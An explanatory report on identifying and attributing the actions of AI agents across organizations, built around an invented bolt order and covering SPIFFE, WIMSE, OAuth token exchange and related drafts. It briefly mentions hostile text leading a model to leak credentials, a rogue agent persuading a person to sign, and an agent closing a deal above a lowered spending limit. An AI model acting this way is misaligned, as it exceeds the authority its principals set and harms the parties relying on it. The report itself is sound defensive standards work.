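# Workload identity and attribution for AI agents acting across organizational boundaries

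## What does it mean to attribute an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools or online services until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to write code and buy supplies, and many of these tasks end in a request to someone else's computer system. Attribution means linking an agent's action to the software that performed it and to the people and organizations behind that software. A supplier may want that link before it ships goods on credit, and a court needs it to decide who pays for a loss.

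Identity systems designed for people and conventional programs only partly support attributing an agent's actions. According to Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a receiving system has to establish who is acting, on whose authority and within what limits. Most agents today use either the login session of the person who launched them or a secret that belongs to no one in particular. The receiving system's log then contains that person's name or no useful name, and nothing that distinguishes the agent.

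### An order for bolts

Mara works for Alder, an invented manufacturer. She tells Alder's purchasing agent to buy 5,000 steel bolts for no more than $2,000. The agent runs on computers that Alder rents from a cloud host. Another company, the model provider, owns the agent's language model and runs it on its own machines. The agent orders from Birch, a supplier, through Birch's application programming interface (API), a set of web addresses that programs can call directly.

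*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) breaks such a task into six steps. It is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In Alder's case, Mara gives the agent her instruction. The agent sends it to the model with a description of the available tools, and the model returns text that selects one, such as a search of Birch's price list. The agent calls Birch's system, which returns the prices. The agent passes them to the model, and the loop repeats until the agent has placed the order and reported back to Mara.

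The model never contacts Birch. The draft forbids giving the model access to Alder's credentials, the data that prove an identity or a permission, because hostile text that the agent reads could cause the model to disclose them.

### Four questions

Now suppose that 50,000 bolts arrive at Alder's gate. "Who did it?" could mean any of these:

1. Which running copy of the software sent the order?
2. Which organization operated that software and controlled its keys?
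3. On whose authority did the software act?
4. Who must answer for the result in law?

The answers can be four different parties. Suppose Alder had hired a procurement firm, Cedar, to run the agent. The fourteenth of the agent's twenty running copies sent the order, Cedar operated that copy, Mara authorized the purchase, and Alder, as the buyer, may owe Birch the money. When Alder runs the agent itself, it is both operator and buyer, which makes it easy to treat the questions as one.

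"The agent" can refer to several things, which makes the software harder to identify. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent (with its instructions and tools), and the workload, a single running process on one machine. One configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent instance" for the model and its supporting software as they run for a particular user, with their own history and memory. It notes that instances of the same agent may behave differently and so may deserve different treatment. If only the fourteenth copy read a misleading web page, Alder needs a record that identifies that copy, or it will have to suspect all twenty.

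A record that identifies the sender may still leave the cause unclear. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three ways the search for a cause can fail. The records may have gaps, they may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm grew out of many actions that were each reasonable. The question of which copy caused the mistake may therefore have no definite answer, even though one particular copy sent Birch the order.

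*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines agent attribution as finding the operator responsible for deploying the agent, even if that operator intended no harm. For example, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent can overwhelm another company's service without the operator knowing. The operator matters because it controls the agent's instructions, tools and machines, and so can stop it.

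Authority links an agent to a principal, the person or organization it acts for. Reid and colleagues find that this link breaks when several people share the account an agent uses, when an agent serves many people and nobody logs who asked for which task, or when the company's directory does not connect the agent to anyone accountable. Authority also changes over time. In one of their examples, a company lowers its procurement agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. Whether the principal authorized that purchase depends on whether the limit at the start of the negotiation or the limit at closing applies.

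Legal responsibility depends on the other three answers but does not follow automatically from them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) places the question "Which AI did it?" before any question of accountability, and calls linking each action to a human principal "thin" identification. The law may or may not hold that human liable, and Chan and colleagues note that an employee, the managers who review an agent's work and the company could each bear some responsibility. Arbel and colleagues think thin identification will prove insufficient, and they propose a new kind of corporation, run by AI systems, that courts could sanction directly. Under current law, agents have no legal personality, so only a person or an organization can be held responsible.

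### What each party can see

The evidence for these answers lies with four companies.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Mara's instruction, the agent's settings, and its calls to the model and to Birch, if Alder logs them | Birch's internal records; orders that an outsider places with a copy of Alder's credentials |
| Cloud host | Alder's customer account, which rented machine ran and when, the network addresses it contacted | Usually, the content of encrypted traffic; Mara's part in the task |
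| Model provider | Text going into and out of the model, with the time, session and account | What the agent then did; its other tools and its machine |
| Birch | The order, its time and network address, and any credential that came with it | Mara's instruction; the model; whether a person or an agent composed the order |

Alder comes closest to a full view if its own agent sent the order. If a thief copies Alder's credentials and uses them from another machine, the order appears in Birch's records but not in Alder's.

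Chocron and colleagues describe the split between the model provider and the affected party as an observability gap. The provider has detailed logs that point to an account, but a complaint from Birch gives it no efficient way to find the right session among the many that ran at the same time. Birch knows what happened to it but not which provider to ask. Neither can name the operator from its own observations. An operator may also rewrite incoming material before passing it to the model, so even a search for Birch's exact words could miss the session.

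### Keys, signatures and tokens

A request can carry evidence that Birch can check for itself, and much of that evidence relies on pairs of keys, which are strings of data. Software generates a private key, which the owner keeps secret, together with a public key, which the owner can give to anyone. Nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. Alder's software signs an order by combining it with the private key to produce a signature, which is another string of data. Birch then uses the public key to check the signature against the order. If anyone changes 5,000 to 50,000 after the order is signed, the check fails.

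If the signature check succeeds, Birch knows that someone who holds the private key signed exactly this text. To learn the signer's name, Birch also needs a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name until a given date. Birch can check the issuer's signature the same way, but it must already have the issuer's public key and some reason to believe what the issuer signs. A trust domain is the set of systems whose identities one authority issues and vouches for. Alder could run a trust domain for its own agents using SPIFFE or WIMSE, two sets of standards for identifying running software, but Birch would still have to decide whether to trust the identities Alder issues.

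A token is data that an issuer gives a program to present with later requests, often to prove that the program has a permission, such as placing orders on Alder's account. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash report and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. If this happened with a token for Alder's account, Birch would receive a valid token and bill Alder.

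Proof of possession guards against this kind of theft. The issuer ties the token to a public key, and Birch accepts the token only if the sender also signs something fresh, such as the request itself, with the matching private key. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot produce that signature, but an attacker who has taken over the running agent may well be able to, because the agent's software can use the key.

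All of this concerns authentication, the check on who the other party is. Authorization is the decision about what that party may do. Birch can be certain that an order comes from Alder's agent and still refuse it because it exceeds the agreed limit. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, adds that when an agent works for a person, both the software and the person who delegates permission to it need to be authenticated. If Birch's system checks only Mara's login, Birch cannot tell her from her agent. If it checks only the agent, Birch cannot tell whether Mara or a colleague wanted the bolts. Neither check covers the agent's conduct. Otsuka and colleagues stress that workload identity can show that a trusted process is connected but cannot guarantee what the process will do next, so a fully authenticated agent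 can still order ten times too many bolts.

### Addresses, names and shared keys

Many online services still rely on weaker signs of identity. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), another Internet Engineering Task Force draft, describes the faults of three of them.

The user-agent string is a short text that a program sends with a web request to identify itself. The sender writes it, so anyone can copy the string that Alder's agent uses. An agent that works through the Chromium browser may also need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, which conflicts with using the string to name Alder.

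An IP address, the number that directs traffic to a machine on the internet, is harder to fake in an ordinary exchange, but on a cloud two parties may claim the same address. The host lists the address because it owns it. Alder, which rents the machine behind it, may also list it as belonging to its agent, but there is little to show that whoever made this second listing is the actual renter. A company can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the company may inherit the bad reputation of whoever used the block before.

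A shared API key is a bearer credential, a secret string that Birch issues to Alder and that Alder's programs send with every call. Unlike the other two methods, it identifies a customer account. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" because they usually last a long time, are awkward to replace and convey no identity. If all twenty copies of the purchasing agent and a stock-control script use one key, Birch can bill Alder but cannot tell the copies apart or identify Mara. The method also scales badly, because an agent that visits thousands of sites would have to arrange a secret with each.

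These signs can still serve as leads. Investigators can combine network logs, platform records and payment trails with court orders until they identify an operator, and Chocron and colleagues accept that this is enough for individual incidents. They object that each incident requires a new inquiry across several companies, with its own permissions and delays.

### One organization and two

Inside Alder, management can solve most of these problems administratively. Alder can keep one directory that lists Mara, every agent and the manager responsible for each agent. One issuer can provide all the credentials, and every system can write to one log. If the security team needs the purchasing department's records, management can order the department to hand them over. Reid and colleagues think existing standards can handle attribution within a single organization. South similarly finds that OAuth,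 the usual standard for granting a program limited access to an account, works well within one trust domain while the agent acts in step with its user, but may fall short across domains or in long unattended tasks.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of surveyed organizations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports from the same survey that organizations often mix methods of identifying agents: 43% use shared or generic service accounts, 36% give an agent its own identity, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or a system across all their environments.

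These remedies are not available between Alder and Birch. Birch cannot look up the fourteenth copy in Alder's directory, and it has no reason to trust Alder's issuer unless the two companies have made an arrangement. Each company keeps its own log, with its own names for things, so someone has to work out which entry at Alder matches which order at Birch. Birch cannot make Alder hand over Mara's instruction without a contract or a court order, and it may have no contract with the cloud host or the model provider.

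Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain. Companies that trade in a common marketplace can repair it if they agree beforehand on a shared identity system and log, and each company signs the records of its own agents. Alder's signature would commit Alder to its version of events but wouldn't prove that version true. On the open internet, there may be no organization with the authority to issue identities to everyone. A commercial platform can identify the agents it hosts, but agents that people run on their own machines have no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel their owners to find one.

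In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the OpenID Foundation (2026) attributes many of the risks to poor governance of trust, such as improvised lists of approved parties, keys that staff register by hand and weak ways of withdrawing access. Better encryption would not fix these problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits NIST's proposed project at first to the easier case of agents used inside enterprises, where an organization has more control over its agents and can see more of what they do. Later work may cover external agents from untrusted sources, such as a new customer's agent dealing with Birch.

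## How does a running agent prove which workload it is?

A certificate links a public key to a name, but it is only useful if the issuer gave it to the right program. When a newly started program asks Alder's issuer for a certificate in the purchasing agent's name, the issuer has to decide whether the program is the purchasing agent. If Alder put a password in the program's settings for the issuer to check, anyone who copied the settings could get a certificate too.

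Workload identity systems identify a program by examining it and the machine it runs on, instead of relying on a stored password. The most widely used standards are SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). The WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is writing related standards.

### From host to certificate

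Alder first picks a name for its trust domain, alder.example, then a name for each workload inside it. The purchasing agent's name is `spiffe://alder.example/purchasing`. Anyone can type that name, so Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have a credential that ties its identifier to a key.

SPIRE, the SPIFFE project's open-source software, has a central server that can sign certificates and a helper program on each host. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) Alder's purchasing agent would get and use its certificate like this:

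1. The server attests the host, which means it checks evidence about the machine. On a rented machine, the helper can present a document in which the cloud host has signed the machine's number and the customer's account number. On Alder's own hardware, the helper can use a key held in a security chip.
2. An administrator registers the workload. The entry contains the identifier, the hosts where the workload may run and the properties its process must have. These can include the operating-system account it runs under, or a hash of the program file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
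3. The purchasing agent starts and asks the helper for its identity, over a channel that only programs on the same machine can reach. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and compares that process with the registered properties.
4. If they all match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate. The helper generates the key pair and sends the public half to the server, which signs a certificate linking it to `spiffe://alder.example/purchasing`.
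5. The helper renews the certificate before it expires. By default a SPIRE certificate lasts an hour, and the helper replaces it about halfway through.
6. When the agent connects to Birch, Birch checks that Alder's issuer signed the certificate, that it has not expired and that the agent can use the matching private key. Birch then looks up the name in its own list of permissions.

Because each certificate lasts only an hour, Alder can mostly let certificates expire instead of cancelling them. If Alder deletes the agent's entry at noon, a certificate issued at 11:45 still works until 12:45 unless Alder warns Birch separately. Kasselman and colleagues also see each renewal as a chance to recheck the agent and its host.

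How much the certificate proves depends on the registration entry. If Alder's entry requires a particular hash, an altered program gets no certificate. If it requires only a particular operating-system account, any program running under that account can get the purchasing agent's certificate. Birch receives the same kind of certificate either way. Kasselman and colleagues leave this choice to each deployment, and suggest that one piece of evidence may be enough where the risk is low. Even with a strict entry, an attacker with full control of the host can deceive the helper and obtain any identity registered for that machine.

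### The WIMSE token and its proof

Certificates suit connections between two machines. For identities that have to travel with individual messages, *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines a Workload Identity Token, a short structured text signed by the issuer. The token contains the workload's identifier and public key, and an expiry time. It can also include the issuer's name and a unique ID. The draft's example is valid for an hour.

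SPIFFE has long had a bearer token of its own. The WIMSE token instead requires proof of possession, so the agent has to send a second token with it, the Workload Proof Token, which it writes and signs itself. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-Proof-Token*, designed it to tie the proof to a particular message. The March 2026 revision defines these fields, among others:

| Field | In an order from Alder | What it guards against |
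|---|---|---|
| Audience | The address of Birch's ordering system | Someone using the proof at a different address |
| Expiry | A time seconds or minutes away | Someone using an old proof |
| Unique ID | A value that will almost certainly never recur | Someone using the proof twice, if Birch remembers the IDs it has seen |
| Token hash | A fingerprint of the agent's identity token | Someone pairing the proof with a different identity token |

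To check an order, Birch reads the trust domain in the identity token and verifies the token with the key it holds for Alder's issuer. It then verifies the proof with the agent's public key from the token. Finally, it compares the four fields with the order it received. If the agent also sends an OAuth access token, the proof can include a hash of that token.

None of these fields covers the order itself, so a faulty program between Alder and Birch's ordering system could change 5,000 bolts to 50,000 and leave the proof valid. WIMSE's other method for individual messages, which uses signed web requests, does require the agent to sign a digest of the content.

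### When a proxy ends the connection

The older way to use these identities is mutual TLS. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, usually only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present one and prove that they hold the matching private key. Everything that then arrives over the connection comes from the party that passed the check, so the agent doesn't need to sign each order.

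Birch's ordering system may never receive the agent's TLS connection, because companies often put a proxy in front of their systems to filter or distribute traffic. The agent's connection ends at the proxy, which opens a second one to the ordering system. The proxy can copy the agent's identifier into the request it forwards, but then both the ordering system and anyone who later investigates using its log must rely on the proxy to have checked the certificate and copied the identifier correctly.

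A proof token passes through the proxy with the order, so the ordering system can check Alder's agent directly. Kasselman and colleagues explain the drawback, which is that the proof has no built-in tie to the encrypted connection. Someone who captures the message may be able to relay it or send it again, which is why the token's audience, short expiry and unique ID matter. Many deployments use both methods. Birch could require mutual TLS at the proxy and a proof token behind it.

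Proxies cause the same problem for evidence about the host. According to the IETF's notes of WIMSE's July 2026 meeting, Tirumal Reddy and Nathanael Ritz proposed carrying this evidence, and the result of checking it, in two new HTTP headers. One participant objected that the evidence must be tied to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability. Reddy replied that a unique value in each request ties it to the session, but the notes don't record a resolution.

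### How Birch comes to trust Alder's issuer

Birch needs the public key of Alder's issuer before it can do any of these checks. In SPIFFE, a trust domain publishes its current public keys in a file called a trust bundle. To federate, the administrators of two domains tell each other where to find their bundles and how to verify the source. Each side's server then fetches the other's bundle regularly, so Alder can change its signing key without notifying Birch. Federation can also be one-way, with Birch accepting Alder's identities but not the reverse.

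Campbell and colleagues leave open how Birch obtains the keys, as long as they arrive by a secure route separate from the token. They forbid Birch to fetch the keys from an issuer's address given in the token, because a forger could put their own address there and supply keys that validate the forged token. Birch must also record which keys belong to which trust domain, so that it doesn't use a key for alder.example to verify one of Cedar's agents.

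A company can make these arrangements by hand with a few suppliers, but doing so with thousands is laborious. At the July meeting, Arndt Schwenkschuster and Yaroslav Rosomakho proposed that each trust domain publish a standard description of itself for others to look up, much as OAuth servers do. One participant asked what such a relationship would mean for authorization. Even with the right key for alder.example, Birch would not know whether to accept its orders.

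Some companies already accept identities issued elsewhere. In *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June IETF meeting, Lombardo and Kasselman linked to instructions for this from OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake. There is no common format yet, so an arrangement made for one service may not work with another.

Once Birch has the key, it still depends on work inside Alder that it cannot see. Alder has to protect its signing key, attest its hosts properly and register properties strict enough to exclude other programs. It also has to remove entries for retired agents, and it must not give an old name to a new agent while Birch's permissions for the old one are still active. If Alder does any of this badly, its certificates still pass every check at Birch. A contract can require Alder to do this work well, and an auditor can inspect it, but the certificate is not evidence that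 Alder has complied or been audited.

### Are agents ordinary workloads?

Kasselman and colleagues argue that an agent is a workload that calls a language model, and so needs no identity protocol of its own. Their draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, combines SPIFFE and WIMSE for identity, OAuth for permissions and an OpenID Foundation system for security warnings. At the June meeting, Kasselman said that fear and uncertainty around AI make everything seem new, and lead people to invent "AI" protocols for problems that existing protocols solve.

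This argument is persuasive for authentication, because Birch checks a signature the same way whether the program behind it follows fixed rules or consults a model, and new protocols tend to repeat old mistakes. But "no new protocol" describes only this document. Kasselman accepted in the same discussion that the gaps it exposes would lead to new work.

The authors are Kasselman (Defakto Security), Jeff Lombardo (Amazon Web Services), Rosomakho (Zscaler), Brian Campbell (Ping Identity), Nick Steele (OpenAI) and Aaron Parecki (Okta). The first version, from March 2026, listed only the first four. Defakto, Ping Identity and Okta sell identity products and would benefit if agents used the existing standards. Kasselman also co-chairs WIMSE with Justin Richer.

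WIMSE has since adopted the draft as a starting point for its work, and members can still change any of it. The IETF's record for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists it as replaced by the group document draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The last revision under the old name was number 03, dated 6 July 2026. The standards it builds on are also unfinished. In June 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed seven active drafts and no completed standard. The group had planned to submit its token for approval in March 2025.

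The draft had broad support within the group, but some members disputed its premise. At the July meeting, one opposed adopting it for now because it conflated two definitions. Another said, "I don't believe all Agents are workload," and asked whether a program with only an account name and a secret counts as one. This matters for an agent on Mara's laptop, which may have no SPIRE helper to attest anything. In June, the draft's authors suggested that a company's device-management software could supply the evidence there. That may work for Alder's own laptops, but not for people who run agents on unmanaged machines. Yaron Sheffer supported the work but thought the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together.

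Other proposals would add features specific to agents. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), written by two Huawei employees, proposes a single credential that identifies both an agent and its owner, with a key for each. It would keep WIMSE's way of issuing credentials and add the owner's signature. The owner could sign the agent's request in advance, act as a gateway for all requests, or answer a challenge from the issuer. Each arrangement has a weakness. For example, a rogue agent might persuade a person to sign, and an attacker who took over the gateway could forge approval for every agent behind it.

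An owner's signature would show Birch that Alder had approved the agent as well as run it. But the owner can be an automated policy engine, so a person may not have reviewed anything. The owner also approves the agent's credential before the agent receives a task, so the signature cannot show that anyone at Alder approved 50,000 bolts.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) addresses platforms that host agents for many customers, where a team may create a new agent for each chat channel or code repository. The person creating an agent usually has no authority to set up credentials at the outside services it will use, so all the customer's agents end up sharing one credential and those services cannot tell them apart. Carleton proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier that the platform never reuses, even if someone renames the agent. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the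 draft states that it does not represent the company's position.

The platform would sign a short statement containing that identifier, valid for five minutes in the draft's example. A customer's administrator would approve the platform's issuer once at each service, which would then accept agents it had never seen. This would let a supplier separate one agent's actions from another's without registering each agent. However, the statement is still a bearer credential. The draft's section on attribution is also little more than a placeholder.

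A third problem arises when one agent starts others to do parts of a task. Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting that these sub-agents often use the parent agent's credentials, so every request seems to come from the same source. Other participants replied that proof of possession should make a credential hard to share, and that OAuth already has ways to prevent sharing. They may be right about sharing between machines, but sub-agents running inside a single process can all use that process's key, and SPIFFE would treat them as one workload.

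These proposals mostly accept the existing cryptography but differ over whether an identity should name a program, an agent with its own history, or an agent together with its owner. The US government has not yet issued guidance on the choice. The NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues only outlines a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. NCCoE, the NIST center in charge, asks on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), whether a practical demonstration or some other product would be most useful. It has published a summary of the comments it received and now reviews new ones as they arrive. It plans to publish a draft project description next.

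### What the certificate leaves open

Suppose the order for 50,000 bolts reaches Birch with a valid certificate for `spiffe://alder.example/purchasing`. If Alder registered a hash of the program, and nobody had taken over the host or stolen the key, Birch can conclude that the registered code, running on an attested machine, sent the order. Birch will probably then want to know which model and instructions the agent used, and which copy of it ran.

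The certificate doesn't identify the model version. Alder's agent calls a model on the provider's machines, which Alder's issuer never examines. The provider could replace the model without changing the agent's program, hash or certificate. Alder could add a field for the model to a WIMSE token, since Campbell and colleagues allow extra fields. But outside a closed group of companies, someone would first have to register the field publicly, and Birch's software must ignore any field it doesn't understand. The field would also contain only Alder's own claim about another company's machine. Ni and Liu point to a proposed format for evidence about an agent's integrity and the origin of its training, but such evidence could cover Alder's case only if a model provider took part.

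The hash can cover only part of the agent's prompt. If Alder stores the agent's standing instructions in the program file, the hash covers them, and any edit requires a new registration. If the agent loads them from a database when it starts, editing them does not change the hash. The hash cannot cover Mara's request for 5,000 bolts or the web pages the agent reads, because they arrive after the agent has its certificate.

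The certificate also doesn't identify the task. During the hour it is valid, the agent may use the same key to buy bolts for Mara and paint for a colleague. Some of these omissions are deliberate. WIMSE's charter excludes personal identities and records of software's origin from the group's work, although the group does want tokens to be able to carry such context. In September 2026, members of the WIMSE mailing list (IETF, 2026) were discussing how to tie a permission to the exact details of a single call.

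Whether the certificate identifies the copy depends on how Alder assigns names. The September 2025 revision of the WIMSE group's architecture document defined a workload as "a running instance of software". The March 2026 revision, by Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, allows a workload to have one or more running instances, so a thousand copies can properly share one identity.

A WIMSE credential can hold only one workload identifier, so Alder must either name each copy separately or give them all the same name. Separate names, such as `spiffe://alder.example/purchasing/14`, would appear and disappear as copies start and stop, and Birch would have to account for this in its permissions. If all the copies share the name `purchasing`, Alder can tell them apart by the unique ID in each token, provided its issuer supports this optional field. Birch would have to log the ID with the order, and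 Alder would have to record which copy received each ID.

A certificate's serial number can serve the same purpose but may be less precise, because SPIRE normally gives the same certificate and key to all the copies on a host that match the same registration entry. If copies 11 to 15 share a machine, Alder can use the serial number on the bolt order to narrow the search to those five, but it needs its own logs to identify copy 14.

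## How does a token show on whose behalf an agent acts?

The certificate for `spiffe://alder.example/purchasing` identifies a piece of software. It contains nothing about Mara, who asked for the bolts, or her right to spend Alder's money. An OAuth token can carry that information to Birch because it can identify a person as well as a program, but whether it does depends on how Alder and Birch set up their systems.

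### How Mara authorizes the agent

Suppose Mara has a login at Birch that can place orders for Alder, and she uses OAuth to give the purchasing agent limited access to it. In OAuth's terms she is the resource owner, the purchasing agent is the client, and Birch's ordering API is the resource server. Birch also runs an authorization server, which asks people for permission and issues tokens. The usual flow has five steps:

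1. The agent sends Mara's browser to Birch's authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants, such as placing orders. OAuth calls these permissions scopes.
2. Mara logs in to the server and approves the list. The agent never sees her password.
3. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a code that works only once.
4. The agent gives the server this code and proves its own identity, ideally with its workload credential.
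5. The server returns an access token, and the agent sends it to the ordering API with each order.

The fields of such a token are called claims. Kasselman and colleagues put Mara's identifier in the `sub` (subject) claim and the agent's in the `client_id` claim, so Birch can log both.

The token contains little about the task. For example, a scope for placing orders permits an order for 50,000 bolts as well as one for 5,000. Someone has to turn Mara's instruction into permissions before the agent requests a token, a step that Kasselman and colleagues leave out of their draft. They don't count it as authorization if Mara clicks yes when the agent asks "Order now?" in its own window. The agent has to get her approval through the authorization server, which can send a prompt to her phone. Otherwise, the only record of her approval would be one that the agent wrote.

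Some agents don't act for a particular person. An agent that restocks bolts every night can request a token in its own name, and Birch's log will then contain no human name. To trace an order to a person, Birch would have to ask Alder who set up the job.

### Acting as Mara or for Mara

An agent often needs a different token from the one it holds, for example to call another system inside Alder. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program trades one token for another at an authorization server. The RFC allows two quite different results.

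With impersonation, the new token identifies only Mara. Any system that receives it treats the agent as Mara, and its log reads "Mara reserved $20,000". Alder's authorization server may identify the token's recipient as an agent, but the standard doesn't require any system to do so. With delegation, the token identifies both Mara and the agent, and the log can read "the purchasing agent, for Mara, reserved $20,000". If Mara denies making the request, the impersonation log cannot show whether she or the agent made it.

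Alder has to set up delegation deliberately. A program that requests a token exchange must send a subject token, which identifies the person it acts for. It may also send an actor token, which identifies the program itself. In the standard's impersonation example, the program sends no actor token, so the new token identifies only the person. Even when a program sends both, Jones and colleagues let each authorization server decide whether the new token identifies both parties. Impersonation is also more practical with older systems, which can already process ordinary user tokens and may have nowhere to log an actor.

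### A token with two agents in it

Suppose the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent, the ordering agent, to place the order with Birch. The ordering agent must first reserve $2,000 in Alder's budget system. It sends Alder's authorization server two things: the token it received from the purchasing agent, as the subject token, and its own workload credential, as the actor token. The server checks both and returns a new token. Decoded, its contents might look like this:

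```
{
  "iss": "https://login.alder.example",
  "aud": "https://budget.alder.example",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "reserve",
  "sub": "mara@alder.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://alder.example/ordering",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://alder.example/purchasing"
    }
  }
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` is the system that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time (noon UTC on 5 December 2026), given in seconds since 1970. The top-level `sub` is Mara, for whom both agents work. The outer `act` (actor) is the ordering agent, which is acting now. The inner `act` is the purchasing agent, which handed the work to the ordering agent. At each further handover, the server would wrap the existing chain in a new `act`, so the earliest actor is always the most deeply nested.

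A related claim, `may_act`, identifies who is allowed to become the actor. If the purchasing agent's token contained `"may_act": {"sub": "spiffe://alder.example/ordering"}`, the authorization server could accept the ordering agent and refuse any other program that presented the same token. The claim is optional, and it does not separately limit what the actor may do or for how long.

The standard by Jones and colleagues requires the budget system to base its access decision on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only", and the system must not consider them in that decision. Suppose Alder discovers at 11:00 that someone has tampered with the purchasing agent. Under the standard, the budget system can't refuse the ordering agent's token just because the purchasing agent appears inside it. Alder's authorization server can refuse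 new exchanges. But if it cancels the purchasing agent's token, tokens derived from that token may keep working, because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one.

The chain therefore gives an investigator a history with few details. Only claims about identity belong inside `act`, so the chain doesn't record when the purchasing agent handed over the task or what limits it set. A single signature from Alder's authorization server covers the whole token, and neither agent signs its own entry.

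### Naming the agent when Mara consents

Mara may have given her approval without seeing the agent's name. An ordinary OAuth consent screen shows the client's name, and the client may be an app that hosts many agents. If Mara uses a chat app called Alder Assistant, she sees a request to let Alder Assistant place orders, no matter which agent will place them.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposes a parameter, `requested_agent`, that identifies the agent in the request for consent. The consent screen should show Mara the app, the agent and the permissions. The authorization server ties its one-time code to Mara, the app and the agent. It exchanges that code for an access token only if it also receives a valid token belonging to the agent she approved. The access token identifies Mara in `sub`, the app in `azp` (authorized party) and the agent in `act`.

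In this design, the agent's name in `act` shows that the app had the agent's token, but not that the agent composed the order. In Senarath's detailed steps, the app sends the agent's token to the authorization server, receives the access token and calls the resource server itself, so it could have composed the order without the agent.

Tobin South, who wrote the OpenID Foundation white paper, proposed a similar separation with colleagues in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Mara and the agent would each have an identity token, and the agent's could also describe its abilities and limits. A delegation token would link the two tokens and set out what the agent may do for her. The paper builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard that adds login to OAuth. It also proposes turning instructions in ordinary language into permissions that a system can enforce and an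 auditor can inspect.

Specialists disagree about which claim should identify the agent. Kasselman and colleagues use `client_id`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) reserves `client_id` for the registered app, `sub` for the person who gives authority, and the `sub` inside `act` for the agent that uses it. If every agent has its own registration, both approaches give the agent the same name. If hundreds of agents on one platform share a registration, `client_id` identifies only the platform. McGuinness also finds that existing standards represent actors inconsistently across token types, so companies have to rely on private conventions.

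### From Alder to Birch

When Mara approves the agent directly at Birch, Alder's own login system takes no part and may have no record of the connection. Identity chaining brings Alder's authorization server into the process. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, set out the steps, which in this case would be:

1. The ordering agent finds out which authorization server protects Birch's ordering API.
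2. It sends its token to Alder's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to Birch's authorization server.
3. Alder's server signs and returns the grant, which in the draft's example is valid for 60 seconds.
4. The agent presents the grant to Birch's server.
5. Birch's server checks the signature with Alder's public key and returns an access token of its own.
6. The agent sends the order to the ordering API with Birch's token.

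Alder's server issues the grant, and Birch's server issues the access token. The ordering API receives only the access token. If Birch discards the grant after step 5, it may later have no statement signed by Alder to produce.

Both servers may add, change or remove claims. Birch may know Mara as `alder-buyer-7`, so one of the servers has to translate her identifier. Alder may also want to withhold details that Birch doesn't need. In an example from Schwenkschuster and colleagues, a bank tells a payment company a customer's $10,000 transaction limit but not that the customer has a premium account. Alder's server can also narrow permissions, so that an agent sent to compare prices can't place orders.

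Birch must reject the grant if it can't identify the subject, so the grant has to include some identifier for Mara. But Schwenkschuster and colleagues don't define a format for the claims that cross the organizational boundary, and they treat the list of services involved earlier as optional, so either server could drop both agents' names without breaking a rule.

The draft advises Birch against issuing a refresh token, which would let the agent renew its access without returning to Alder. Without one, the agent has to present a valid grant again when its access token expires, and ask Alder for a new grant if the old one has expired. This lets Alder cut off the agent when Mara leaves the company and log each request for a grant.

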